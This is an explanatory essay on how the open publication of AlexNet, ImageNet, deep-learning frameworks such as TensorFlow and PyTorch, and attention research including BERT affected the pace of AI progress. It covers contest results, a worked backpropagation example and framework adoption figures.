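# How the open release of AlexNet, TensorFlow, PyTorch and attention research affected the pace of AI progress

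## What was released, and what it would take to show that it mattered

Most of the ideas and tools behind today's AI became public between 2012 and 2018. University groups and companies, especially Google and Facebook, published their papers and often their software for free. People who argue about openness in AI often cite a few of these releases: AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognises what is in a photograph; TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software researchers use to build such programs; and the research on attention, an operation that lets a program weigh the parts of its input against one another. The attention research led in 2017 to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. It seems obvious that the field moved faster because this work was public, but how much faster is hard to establish because we can't observe the same years without the releases.

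### Networks, training and frameworks

AlexNet and the Transformer are both neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a missing word, by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on the network's weights (or parameters), which are adjustable numbers that start at random and take useful values only through training. The network's architecture is its design, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect. In a training run, a computer feeds the network many examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history for the Computer History Museum, explains that the standard procedure, backpropagation, works through the layers from the output backwards.

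BERT, a language network that Google published in October 2018, is a good worked example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a Transformer to predict missing words from the words on both sides. They hid 15 per cent of the words in each passage, had the network predict them, and adjusted its weights, repeating the process a million times. The larger of the two main versions has 340 million weights. This stage, called pre-training, took four days on between 4 and 16 Cloud TPUs, the AI processors that Google rents out, according to the notes that accompany the code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020). A much shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adapts the network to a particular job, such as answering questions about a text, using as few as several thousand labelled examples.

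Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch spare researchers most of the programming. Researchers describe the architecture in a few lines, and the framework calculates the weight adjustments and runs the arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. Groups compare their networks on benchmarks, which are fixed tests with agreed scoring rules. On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) reported a score of 93.2 for BERT, against 91.6 for the best earlier system and 91.2 for people.

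### What "open" meant in each case

An open release makes a paper, code, a trained model or a dataset available to anyone. Each can be released without the others, and the landmark releases differed a good deal in which they included. In the table, a dash means that the column does not apply.

| Date | Release | Paper | Code | Weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002; version 7 in 2011 | Torch (framework) | Yes | Open source | – | – |
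| From 2008 | Theano (framework, Montreal) | 2010 | Open source | – | – |
| 2009; contest from 2010 | ImageNet (labelled photographs) | 2009 | – | – | Yes, for research use |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet | Yes | An earlier library only; AlexNet's own code in 2025 | None in 2012 | ImageNet, already available |
| December 2013 | Caffe (framework, Berkeley) | 2014 | Open source | Yes, including a rebuilt AlexNet | – |
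| September 2014 | Attention paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | Yes | Yes | None with the paper | Public translation texts |
| November 2015 | TensorFlow (framework, Google) | Yes | Open source | – | – |
| 2016 | PyTorch (framework, Facebook) | 2017, fuller in 2019 | Open source | – | – |
| June 2017 | Transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* | Yes | Open source, in the tensor2tensor library | None with the paper | Public translation texts |
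| October–November 2018 | BERT | Yes | Open source | Yes | No |

The AlexNet paper was published without its code. Hsu points out that many of the copies of the program now in circulation are recreations that other people wrote from the paper. However, Alex Krizhevsky, who built the network, had already put an earlier code library online; an encyclopaedia entry, *AlexNet*, dates that repository to 28 June 2011. For AlexNet he extended the library to train across several GPUs, but the public project page, *cuda-convnet*, lists that feature as new only in July 2014. So for nearly two years other groups had the method, the data and much of the code, but had to write the multi-GPU part themselves.

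Anyone could download BERT's weights and use them the same day, under a licence that also allowed changes and resale, but repeating Google's training run exactly was harder. *Smaller BERT Models* explains that the developers could not release the processed training text, that one of its two sources, a corpus of books, was no longer available for download from its collectors, and that the published data-preparation code differed from the program used for the paper. The OSAI Index, an academic catalogue of AI releases, divides openness into fourteen items, from weights and training code to documentation of the hardware. Its entry *BERT* lists the model's licensing as "weights under apache 2.0, training data unclear".

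Frameworks are open in another sense, because their open-source licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the code. That does not mean everyone contributes equally to it. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, examined who wrote the code of TensorFlow and PyTorch up to September 2022. The host company made roughly 80 per cent of the commits (recorded changes) that came from companies. Google had started TensorFlow in 2011 for its own research and products, four years before releasing it to the public.

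### The claim in its 2026 form

In July 2026 Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked readers to imagine the slowdown if each frontier laboratory had needed its own framework. Yann LeCun, who founded the Facebook laboratory that developed PyTorch, listed PyTorch among the releases that had done good. David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, replied that frontier models cost far more than ordinary software.

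The Chinese company Moonshot AI had prompted debate about openness that month by unveiling Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promising to publish its weights by 27 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Ball also called such models "inherently decelerationist", and *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, agrees with him on that point, although the newsletter favours open models. Free near-frontier models push down the prices that closed laboratories can charge. Those laboratories then have less profit to put into the next model, and investors supply less capital because they expect lower returns. The newsletter expects the same free models to speed up the spread of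 AI through the rest of the economy, because they make AI cheaper to start using and let businesses adapt a model to their own work.

Manheim's point about cost matters here, but a high cost can count for or against open release. A laboratory with a frontier budget could pay for its own framework, as Google did from 2011, so PyTorch may save such a laboratory little money, however much time it saves. Giving away an expensive model may remove the income that would have paid for its successor. But the more something costs to make, the more a free copy saves everyone who would otherwise have had to make it or go without. We cannot tell from cost alone which effect is larger. An answer for frontier weights in 2026 also does not apply to a paper or framework from the 2010s, because those did not threaten anyone's revenue as directly.

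### What "pace" measures

Benchmark scores are the usual measure of progress, but it is hard to judge a release by them. BERT would have achieved the same score on SQuAD if Google had kept it secret. The release could only change what other people did next, so its effect would show in later scores, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in between. Benchmarks also leave less room for measurable improvement as scores rise, and the best system before BERT had already passed the human score on SQuAD.

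Another way to measure pace is by how much computation a network needs to reach a given level of performance. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts that computation. Moonshot puts the gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 at about 2.5 times. Interconnects traces part of K3's design to Gated Delta Networks, which owed much to academic research. The architecture moved quickly from an open paper in late 2024 to frontier models by mid-2026. But Moonshot's figure covers several changes, including better training data, so nobody can credit all of the gain to the published architecture.

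Pace can also mean the number of people able to contribute, and the BERT release had its clearest effect on that number. In October 2018, pre-training the smaller main version from scratch took about two weeks on one Cloud TPU and cost about 500 dollars. Devlin and Chang wrote that anyone starting from Google's weights could train a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on the same hardware, or in a few hours on a single GPU. By 5 November, researchers at the company Hugging Face had a PyTorch version that reproduced Google's results. But most of the larger network's results could not be reproduced on a GPU with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, which excluded many university groups.

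One of these measures can rise while another falls. If Ball is right about investment and the newsletter is right about diffusion, open weights slow progress at the frontier but increase the number of people working behind it.

### Closing one release, closing the whole field

Claiming that a release sped up progress means comparing what happened with a counterfactual in which the release did not happen. The phrase "if it had been kept private" can refer to two different counterfactuals. In the first, closing one release, a single work stays private while the rest of the field goes on publishing. In the second, closing the whole field, all leading groups keep their papers, code and tools private. Nayebi's question about frameworks concerns the second, at least for that one kind of tool. LeCun's mention of PyTorch concerns a single release, and PyTorch had public alternatives.

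BERT's history shows that the importance of a release depends on what else is public. Google's researchers built on their company's own Transformer and on recent outside work on pre-training, which Devlin and Chang list: OpenAI's Generative Pre-Training (the first GPT), ELMo and ULMFiT. If OpenAI alone had kept GPT private, ELMo and ULMFiT would still have shown that pre-training on plain text works, and Google might well have arrived at BERT anyway, perhaps somewhat later. GPT's publication mattered little in that case because there were public substitutes. If everyone had kept everything private, OpenAI would have had no Transformer paper from which to build GPT, and Google would have seen none of the three outside results. In a field that closed, a single published paper could be the only source of an idea for everyone who had not found it themselves.

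Adding up the effects of single releases would badly understate the effect of openness as a whole, as a hypothetical example shows. Five laboratories each produce one useful idea a year, and a system needs ten ideas. If every laboratory publishes and none duplicates another's work, all ten ideas are available after two years. If one laboratory hides one idea, the other four, which together produce four ideas a year, need three months to find it again, and the laboratory that hid it is not delayed. If all five hide everything, each needs ten years. Ten separate three-month delays add up to two and a half years, whereas closing the whole field delays the system by eight years.

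The example overstates the benefit of openness, though, because it assumes that no two laboratories have the same idea. If all five hit on the same idea every year, they need ten years whether they publish or not. When laboratories often rediscover each other's ideas, any one release is easier to replace, and each laboratory gains less from reading the others' work. Some of the progress also came from hardware and data rather than shared ideas. Devlin and Chang call Cloud TPUs the missing piece that made BERT work so well, and Hsu gives similar weight to GPUs and the large amount of web data in the case of AlexNet. Chips would have kept improving in a closed field too, even if fewer people had known how to use them.

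The available evidence bears more on withholding a single release than on closing the whole field. The historical record can show who used which release and when, but not whether they needed it to be released. BERT, for example, is based on the Transformer, which Google would have had even without publishing it. Users' reports add how much people believe a tool saved them, though they usually haven't tried to do the same work without it. Statistical studies compare many releases, or the same groups before and after one, and can estimate the effect of a typical release in a field that otherwise stays open. Cases of independent rediscovery indicate how long a substitute would have taken to appear, but they are much weaker evidence about a closed field, because the rediscoverers were mostly reading the same open literature. Scaling experiments train older and newer architectures at several sizes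 to measure how much computation an idea saves, but they don't show how long researchers would have had to do without it. Natural experiments come closer to the closed field. In these, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a secrecy order or a change in access to materials, affects some scientists and not others, so comparing the two groups can reveal its effect. The best ones come from other sciences, and applying their results to AI takes some argument. Leading AI laboratories have partly closed the field in the last few years by publishing less, but spending on computation rose steeply over the same period, and the frameworks and papers of 2012 to 2018 stayed public.

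## The historical record of AlexNet

AlexNet is the closest of the landmark releases to an experiment in partial openness. The paper and the data were public, but the winning program stayed private until 2025, so the years in between show how well other groups managed without it.

### What was public, and when

Before AlexNet, Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed ImageNet in 2009 and opened a yearly contest in 2010, in which every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories. To keep the scoring fair, the organisers released the test photographs without labels and marked each team's answers on a server, as they explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The standard score is top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right category is not among a program's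 five best guesses. PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which the organisers modelled theirs, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photographs in 2010.

Krizhevsky was giving away GPU code well before AlexNet. His home page offers routines that he last updated in May 2010. The project page for *cuda-convnet* lists 29 June 2011 as its starting date. Its source files carry a two-clause BSD licence dated 2011, which requires only that the copyright notice and disclaimer stay with the code.

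Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in a nine-page paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in autumn 2012. Krizhevsky had already presented AlexNet in October at a computer-vision conference in Florence. Google then bought DNNresearch, the company the three had formed, and with it the rights to AlexNet's code. Krizhevsky worked at Google from March 2013 to September 2017.

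Krizhevsky opened another project there, *cuda-convnet2*, on 16 June 2014. It added the missing multi-GPU training, along with instructions for preparing the data and a worked training example. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists an exported copy under the Apache 2.0 licence. Krizhevsky benefited from releasing the code, because an engineer at the Chinese company Tencent contributed changes that made some of the core routines 50 per cent faster. The source code of Caffe2, a framework that merged into PyTorch, later included a copy of *cuda-convnet2*.

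The program that won the 2012 contest took much longer to appear. In 2020 Hsu asked Krizhevsky whether the Computer History Museum could publish it, and Krizhevsky passed the question to Hinton, who was then at Google. Negotiations lasted five years, and part of the work was deciding which of many versions to publish. The museum released the 2012 version as open source on 20 March 2025. Researchers had long since stopped needing the code, but Hsu wanted it for its historical significance.

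### Rebuilding the network from the paper

Krizhevsky and his co-authors published most of what a reader needed to reproduce their network, starting with how they prepared the photographs. They shrank each one until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut out the central square and subtracted the average image. During training they showed the network random patches of 224 by 224 pixels and their mirror images. This data augmentation multiplied the training set by 2,048, though many of the patches were nearly the same. They also varied the colours slightly, which cut the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point.

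AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, so each filter can detect the same pattern anywhere. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which move 4 pixels at a time. The next four have 256, 384, 384 and 256 smaller filters. Two layers of 4,096 units each follow, with every unit connected to everything in the previous layer. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 60 million weights.

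Between layers, AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Most earlier networks used a curve that flattens out for large inputs, and where the curve is flat, training barely changes the weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two in a four-layer network, and the ReLU version reached the same training error six times faster.

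With so many weights, the network could have memorised its training photographs. To prevent this, the Toronto group used dropout. At every training step, they switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, so that no unit could depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. The network was also too big for one graphics card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers.

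They trained on 128 photographs at a time. For each weight *w*, they kept a running adjustment *v* and updated both at every step:

*v* ← 0.9*v* − 0.0005*εw* − *εg*
*w* ← *w* + *v*

Here *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, averaged over the 128 photographs. The first term keeps most of the previous adjustment, the second pulls the weight slightly towards zero, and the third moves it in the direction that reduces the error. The step size *ε* started at 0.01. Training made about 90 passes through the data and took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. The cards cost about 500 dollars each, according to the encyclopaedia entry *AlexNet*.

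The AlexNet paper does not record when the group lowered the step size, which they did by hand, dividing it by ten whenever the error stopped improving. Filters 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time do not fit evenly across 224 pixels, so anyone rebuilding the network had to decide how to handle the edge. Krizhevsky had also spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, and the paper contains little about what failed. The contest error rate of 16.4 per cent came from averaging five networks, compared with 18.2 per cent for a single network.

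The paper directed readers to *cuda-convnet* for the GPU code, which included fast convolution, ReLU and routines for random cropping and mirroring. But the library's data loaders handled only CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, and its feature list did not include dropout. Another programmer added dropout to a public copy in June 2013, about eight months after the talk in Florence. In their slides from the contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues showed how to keep the GPUs busy. While the GPUs trained on one batch, the computer copied the next to GPU memory, transformed a third and loaded a fourth from disk.

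Many people who have since used "AlexNet" have used a version slightly different from the 2012 design. The one that comes with PyTorch, documented on its page *AlexNet*, follows a later paper by Krizhevsky.

### How quickly other teams caught up

The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and count only teams that used the training data provided. The 2015 figure comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which also puts a trained person's error at about 5 per cent.

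| Year | Winner | Type of system | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | Convolutional network | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | Convolutional network | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | Convolutional network | 3.57 |

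Without AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet results would have looked no better than those of 2011. The second-best team had a top-5 error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, although the organisers had changed some of the categories between the two years.

The next contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three combined, and most entries used deep convolutional networks. Eighteen teams entered the classification task, and within about a year of AlexNet's result, nine of them had matched or beaten its 16.4% error rate. Some teams were very small. The organisers list only Matthew Zeiler for the winning entry from Clarifai, and Andrew Howard reached 13.6% under the name of his own consultancy. Zeiler chose his architectures with a technique for visualising what each layer responds to, and trained them using GPU methods from his earlier work and dropout from Toronto. OverFeat,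 from LeCun's group at New York University, scored 14.2% and won the contest for locating objects as well as naming them.

Comparing the same groups before and after AlexNet is more informative than comparing winners. The error of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG) fell from 27.0 percent in 2012 to 15.2 in 2013 and 7.3 in 2014. The University of Amsterdam's error halved in a year, from 29.6 to 14.3. But the Tokyo group that came second in 2012 improved only to 24.4 in 2013 and 18.3 in 2014, about what a single AlexNet had scored two years earlier. Publication made the method available to all of them at once, but some groups took twice as long as others to get it working.

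Software that others could run came at the end of this first year. A Berkeley team that included Yangqing Jia entered the 2013 contest with a network called DeCAF and scored 19.2. Jia's framework Caffe, which included a rebuilt AlexNet, followed in December 2013, fourteen months after Florence. Russakovsky and colleagues report that VGG built its 2014 entry, which had up to 19 layers, on Caffe, and at least three other teams credited it that year. Among other toolkits, Pylearn2's *Linear Transform* page describes wrappers around Krizhevsky's public GPU code, while CXXNET's programmers wrote their own code and used it to train AlexNet's structure.

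Knowledge also spread through people. Google's winning team in 2014 included Jia and Pierre Sermanet, who was listed first on the OverFeat paper, so Google could draw on their experience directly, whatever they had published. The public model list of BAIR, Berkeley's AI research group, later also included a rebuilt version of Google's winning network, trained almost exactly as Google's paper described.

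### Donoho's thesis, and how well it fits

The statistician David Donoho thinks this kind of sharing is the main reason the field has moved so fast. His *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) identifies three practices that had to be combined: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and holding open contests with a fixed score. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher hears of a new result, reruns the experiment within minutes, changes something and posts a better score, which prompts someone else to do the same. More people can contribute, and they waste less effort wondering whether a reported gain is real. Donoho argues that without these practices, the progress of the past decade would have taken more than ten years.

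Donoho also describes what happens when a practice is missing. When competitors share data and a contest but no code, as in the million-dollar Netflix prize of 2009, they learn who won but cannot build on the winner's program. He distinguishes this from an older academic standard, "in-principle reproducibility", under which researchers publish a paper with some code and data, and a careful reader can eventually repeat the work roughly, after running into undocumented steps. AlexNet in 2012 fits that older standard closely. Donoho writes that if machine learning had stayed with it, the field "might well be today stuck at long-ago performance levels".

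The contest results do not support such a strong claim. Between 2012 and 2013, when nobody outside Toronto and Google had the winning program, the winning error fell by 29 per cent and nine teams caught up. The results fit a weaker version of the thesis better. In the following year, with Caffe available, the error fell by 43 per cent and the number of teams rose from 24 to 36, as Donoho would predict. But the teams of 2014 also had another year to learn, and more companies had started to invest. One contest before Caffe and one after it are not enough to separate these causes.

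The three practices are also not enough to produce rapid progress by themselves. The data and the contest were both open from 2010, but the hand-designed systems improved only a little. Donoho's own example of protein folding is similar. He reports that CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, had followed all three practices since the 1990s with gradual gains, until DeepMind entered with far more computing power and won. Open contests seem to spread a good method quickly once somebody has it, but they are less reliable at producing one.

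Donoho does not think AlexNet was essential. If another method had won in 2012, he argues, the money and talent would have gone into improving that one, with similar results. He cites later work on an architecture that was easier to explain, needed less computation and, he says, could have produced the same jump in accuracy. He may be right, but his argument relies on hindsight, since the best alternative entered in 2012 was almost ten percentage points behind. On the two counterfactuals, Donoho is claiming that closing one release would have slowed progress only slightly and that closing the whole field would have slowed it a great deal, but the AlexNet record can be used to test only the first claim.

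### The result, the data, the paper or the code

The result, the paper and the data were all public by the end of 2012, so no comparison can isolate the effect of each, but the order of events still allows a rough ranking of their effects.

The original code probably mattered least. Other groups matched AlexNet without it within a year, and by the time it was released it was only of historical interest. The public library, cuda-convnet, may have helped more, since it spared newcomers the hardest GPU programming, but the organisers credited the paper in their lists of teams and did not record who used the library.

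AlexNet's public result probably mattered most, because nearly all of its techniques were already public before the contest. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, other researchers had used ReLU and data augmentation, and Hinton's group had described dropout earlier in 2012. DanNet, a Swiss network, had even combined convolutional networks with GPUs and won four image contests in 2011. But those contests used smaller datasets, and Hsu writes that they did not sway the field of computer vision. AlexNet swayed it with a ten-point lead on a large test with hidden answers. Veteran researchers in Florence doubted the result at first, but a year later most contestants had switched to convolutional networks.

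That lead depended on ImageNet in two ways. The network needed more than a million labelled photographs, and even then it overfitted without dropout and data augmentation. The contest also made the score hard to dismiss, because all entries were evaluated on the same test. The data was indispensable, but it had already been available for two earlier contests, so it cannot by itself explain why the change came in 2013.

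The paper's effect is harder to estimate. If the Toronto group had announced its score and general approach, a large convolutional network on GPUs, but withheld the details, rivals would still have had cuda-convnet, the dropout paper and a strong reason to try. Krizhevsky had needed about a year to get from cuda-convnet to AlexNet without knowing whether it would work. A capable group that knew it had worked might have needed a few months longer than it did with the paper, perhaps as much as a year longer. For a group like Tokyo's, which took two years even with the paper, the delay could have been longer. These are guesses, but they suggest that withholding only the paper would have delayed the leading groups by months.

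None of this applies to a closed field, where Krizhevsky would have had no ImageNet to train on and no contest in which to show that his method worked. His rivals would not have had the dropout paper or his software library.

### Would faster chips have done it anyway?

One objection is that GPUs were improving so quickly that neural networks would have taken over regardless of what anyone published. The AlexNet paper lends this some support, since it predicted better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Krizhevsky's report on an early version of his code, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (2009), found that convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Convolutions took up 90 per cent of training time.

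Chips also kept getting better at training neural networks. According to mloss's *Project details for CXXNET*, an entry in a directory of machine-learning software, CXXNET trained AlexNet's structure at 211 photographs a second on one GeForce 780 card. At that speed, 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs take just under six days. A single newer card could therefore do the work of Krizhevsky's two, without his arrangement for splitting the network between them. Each generation of cards made the experiment easier for others to try. If AlexNet had remained private, another group would very likely have shown the same thing within a few years.

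But a lack of suitable GPUs did not hold the other contestants back in 2012. By June 2011, Krizhevsky's public library was already written for the generation of GPUs he used for AlexNet. A half-sized version of the network that ran on one GPU was only 1.2 points worse than the full one, and would still have beaten the best earlier published system by about seven points. The University of Amsterdam used a GPU in its 2011 entry to speed up the method its researchers already believed in, which was training a classifier on hand-designed features.

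Faster chips also needed suitable software. When Krizhevsky wrote his first convolution routines in 2009, he had found no other implementation of the kind he needed. Some of the speed came from ideas such as ReLU, which made a small test network train six times faster, although the gain varies from network to network. If GPUs double in speed every two years or so, hardware alone would take about five years to deliver a sixfold gain.

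Better hardware would therefore probably have brought the shift eventually, but it does not explain why so many teams changed method within one year. The graphics cards on sale in 2013 were somewhat faster than those of 2012, while what the contestants knew about convolutional networks had changed completely.

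## The historical record of the frameworks, and what their users report

Rebuilding AlexNet in 2012 took months of programming that had little to do with the ideas in the paper. Frameworks removed most of that work. Several were already public when Google released TensorFlow, so their history is a good test of how much an open release adds when researchers already have alternatives.

### What a framework does

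The most tedious job that a framework takes over is working out how to adjust the weights. Consider a network with two layers and a single unit in each. It multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w*₁, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight *w*₂:

*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*)

*y* = *w*₂*h*

*E* = (*y* − *t*)²

Here *t* is the desired output and *E* is the error. To train the network, we need the slope of *E* with respect to each weight. The chain rule of calculus gives it as the product of the slopes of all the steps between that weight and the error:

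∂*E*/∂*w*₂ = 2(*y* − *t*) × *h*

∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = 2(*y* − *t*) × *w*₂ × *s* × *x*

The factor *s* is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when *w*₁*x* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Suppose *x* = 2, *t* = 2, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 3. Then *h* is 1, *y* is 3 and the error is 1. The slope for *w*₂ is 2 and the slope for *w*₁ is 12. If we subtract a hundredth of its slope from each weight, *w*₁ becomes 0.38, *w*₂ becomes 2.98, and the error falls to about 0.07.

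In PyTorch the same calculation looks like this:

```python
w1 = torch.tensor(0.5, requires_grad=True)
w2 = torch.tensor(3.0, requires_grad=True)
h = torch.relu(w1 * 2.0)
E = (w2 * h - 2.0) ** 2
E.backward()
```

The last line uses automatic differentiation to calculate both slopes, 12 and 2, and stores them with the weights. Paszke, Gross and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyTorch* that the framework records each operation as it runs, then works back through the record from the error to the weights. One backward pass gives the slopes for every weight, whether there are two or 340 million. Someone working by hand would have to derive the formulas again to add a third layer. In the program, adding the layer takes another line or two, and the call to `backward()` stays the same.

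Frameworks also give researchers access to kernels, which are routines that carry out one operation, such as a convolution, very quickly on a particular chip. Krizhevsky wrote his own for AlexNet. Later frameworks mostly use cuDNN, a library from the chip maker Nvidia. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) report in *TensorFlow* that version 4 of cuDNN ran several popular image networks two to four times as fast as version 2. When Paszke and colleagues timed PyTorch against five other frameworks, it came within 17 per cent of the fastest on every network they tried. They attribute this to the frameworks using the same Nvidia libraries for most of the arithmetic. Much of the frameworks' speed therefore comes from Nvidia, which had an incentive to improve its libraries in order to sell chips, regardless of what Google and Facebook published.

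The other parts of a framework save time less dramatically. They include standard rules for updating the weights, routines that load and shuffle the data while the GPU works, and ready-made layers such as convolutions and dropout.

### Building a graph first, or running line by line

The original TensorFlow made researchers work in two stages. First, each line like those above added an operation to a graph without running it. The graph was a plan of the whole computation, in which arrays of numbers pass from one operation to the next. The researcher then supplied the inputs and named the results to calculate, and TensorFlow ran only the operations those results required. Abadi and colleagues chose this design because software that has the whole plan in advance can divide the work among many machines. In principle, the same graph can run on a cluster of servers or on a phone.

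The two stages made mistakes harder to find. A researcher who printed *h* while building the graph saw a description of an operation instead of the number 1, and had to start a separate session to get the number. A loop whose length depended on the data also needed special graph operations.

PyTorch runs each line as soon as the program reaches it, so researchers can print a variable to see its value and use the ordinary loops and debugging tools of Python, a language most of them already knew. Paszke and colleagues were willing to lose 10 per cent of speed, but not 100 per cent, for a much simpler tool.

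Horace He, then a student at Cornell, argued in The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019) that this was a good trade for researchers, who typically ran small experiments on fewer than eight GPUs and cared most about how soon they could try the next idea. A company with a product to run might save millions from the same 10 per cent. He also blamed TensorFlow for changing its programming interface too often. He had spent that summer as an intern on the PyTorch team, but the TensorFlow developers evidently saw the problem too, because they made line-by-line execution the default in version 2. PyTorch had moved in the opposite direction in late 2018 by adding a way to turn finished programs into graphs.

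### From Theano to JAX

By November 2015, researchers could choose among at least four open frameworks. Theano built a graph and compiled it into fast code. Torch ran code line by line, but its users had to write in Lua, which few scientists knew. Caffe was fast, but users had to describe their networks in a set format. Chainer, which appeared that year, ran Python code line by line but was slower.

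In 2011, Google developed a private framework, DistBelief, that could spread training over thousands of processor cores. According to the blog post that announced TensorFlow (Dean and Monga, 2015), Google used DistBelief to train GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. GoogLeNet only narrowly beat the network that Oxford's group had built on the public framework Caffe. One contest proves little, but it suggests that a rich company could do very well with a private framework, and that a university could stay close behind with a public one.

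DistBelief had serious drawbacks even for Google. Abadi and colleagues write that trying a new training rule or an unusual architecture meant changing its core C++ code, while most of its users preferred simpler languages such as Python. Dean and Monga add that it depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that sharing research code outside the company was "nearly impossible". Google designed TensorFlow to fix both problems and released it on 9 November 2015 under the Apache 2.0 licence.

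The first public version of TensorFlow could not spread training over several machines, but Google added this feature during the following year. *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year* (Stone, 2016) counts more than 480 contributors (including Google staff), more than 10,000 commits, and over 3,000 related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had decided to use TensorFlow for all its research.

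Some competitors contributed to TensorFlow, some released their own frameworks, and some did both. Microsoft had CNTK, the Chinese company Baidu had PaddlePaddle, and Facebook had Caffe2. *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems* (2025) found from TensorFlow's change log that developers at Microsoft, Huawei, IBM and Intel were contributing code by 2016. Nvidia began contributing heavily in 2017 and tuned the framework for its own chips.

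PyTorch began in 2016 with a small group at Facebook. The company's account, *PyTorch builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook* (2021), says the group tried Theano and Torch, borrowed ideas from Chainer and from Autograd, a small academic package for automatic differentiation, and produced PyTorch after "months of development". Soumith Chintala (2021), in *Growing open-source from Torch to PyTorch*, recalls rumours that TensorFlow had 10 to 30 times as many developers. The PyTorch team decided to serve only researchers at first. Autograd's developers later built JAX, which Google released in 2018. JAX could calculate second derivatives far faster than TensorFlow or PyTorch could at the time, which matters for some kinds of research.

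### Why the companies gave them away

Google wanted outsiders to be able to run its research code, and its engineers hoped for improvements in return. According to Stone, the release was meant to accelerate machine-learning research. Osborne and colleagues quote a statement in which Jeff Dean hoped that other researchers would adopt TensorFlow to express their algorithms and help build it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has spoken about outside developers' improvements to PyTorch.

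The companies also had commercial reasons. A popular framework makes recruitment easier because new employees already know the company's tools. Horace He thought that Google promoted TensorFlow largely to help its cloud business, which gave Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia a reason to support the main alternative. Adams and Khomh likewise found in *The Diversity Crisis of Software Engineering for AI* that companies drove most of the leading open frameworks and optimised them for particular cloud services.

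Given these motives, the field would probably not have gone without a good open framework for long. If Google had kept TensorFlow private, its competitors would still have wanted cheap improvements, recruits and influence over the tools that everyone used. However, *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems* describes PyTorch as Facebook's competitive response to TensorFlow. If so, a private TensorFlow might have meant a later or smaller PyTorch. Chintala and Facebook trace PyTorch mainly to Torch and to the needs of their own researchers, which TensorFlow's release did not create. Both accounts could be partly true, since researchers may have started the project for their own use and Facebook may have funded its growth to compete with Google.

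### Who used which framework

Horace He counted the papers at five large conferences that used each framework:

| Conference | Subject | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL | Language | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL | Language | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
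| ICML | Machine learning | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |

Across the five combined, PyTorch's share of the two frameworks' papers rose from 38 to 67 per cent in one year. The wider research literature was more evenly split. Gradient Flow's *One simple graphic* found about 1,800 papers from the first half of 2019 that mentioned TensorFlow and a similar number that mentioned PyTorch.

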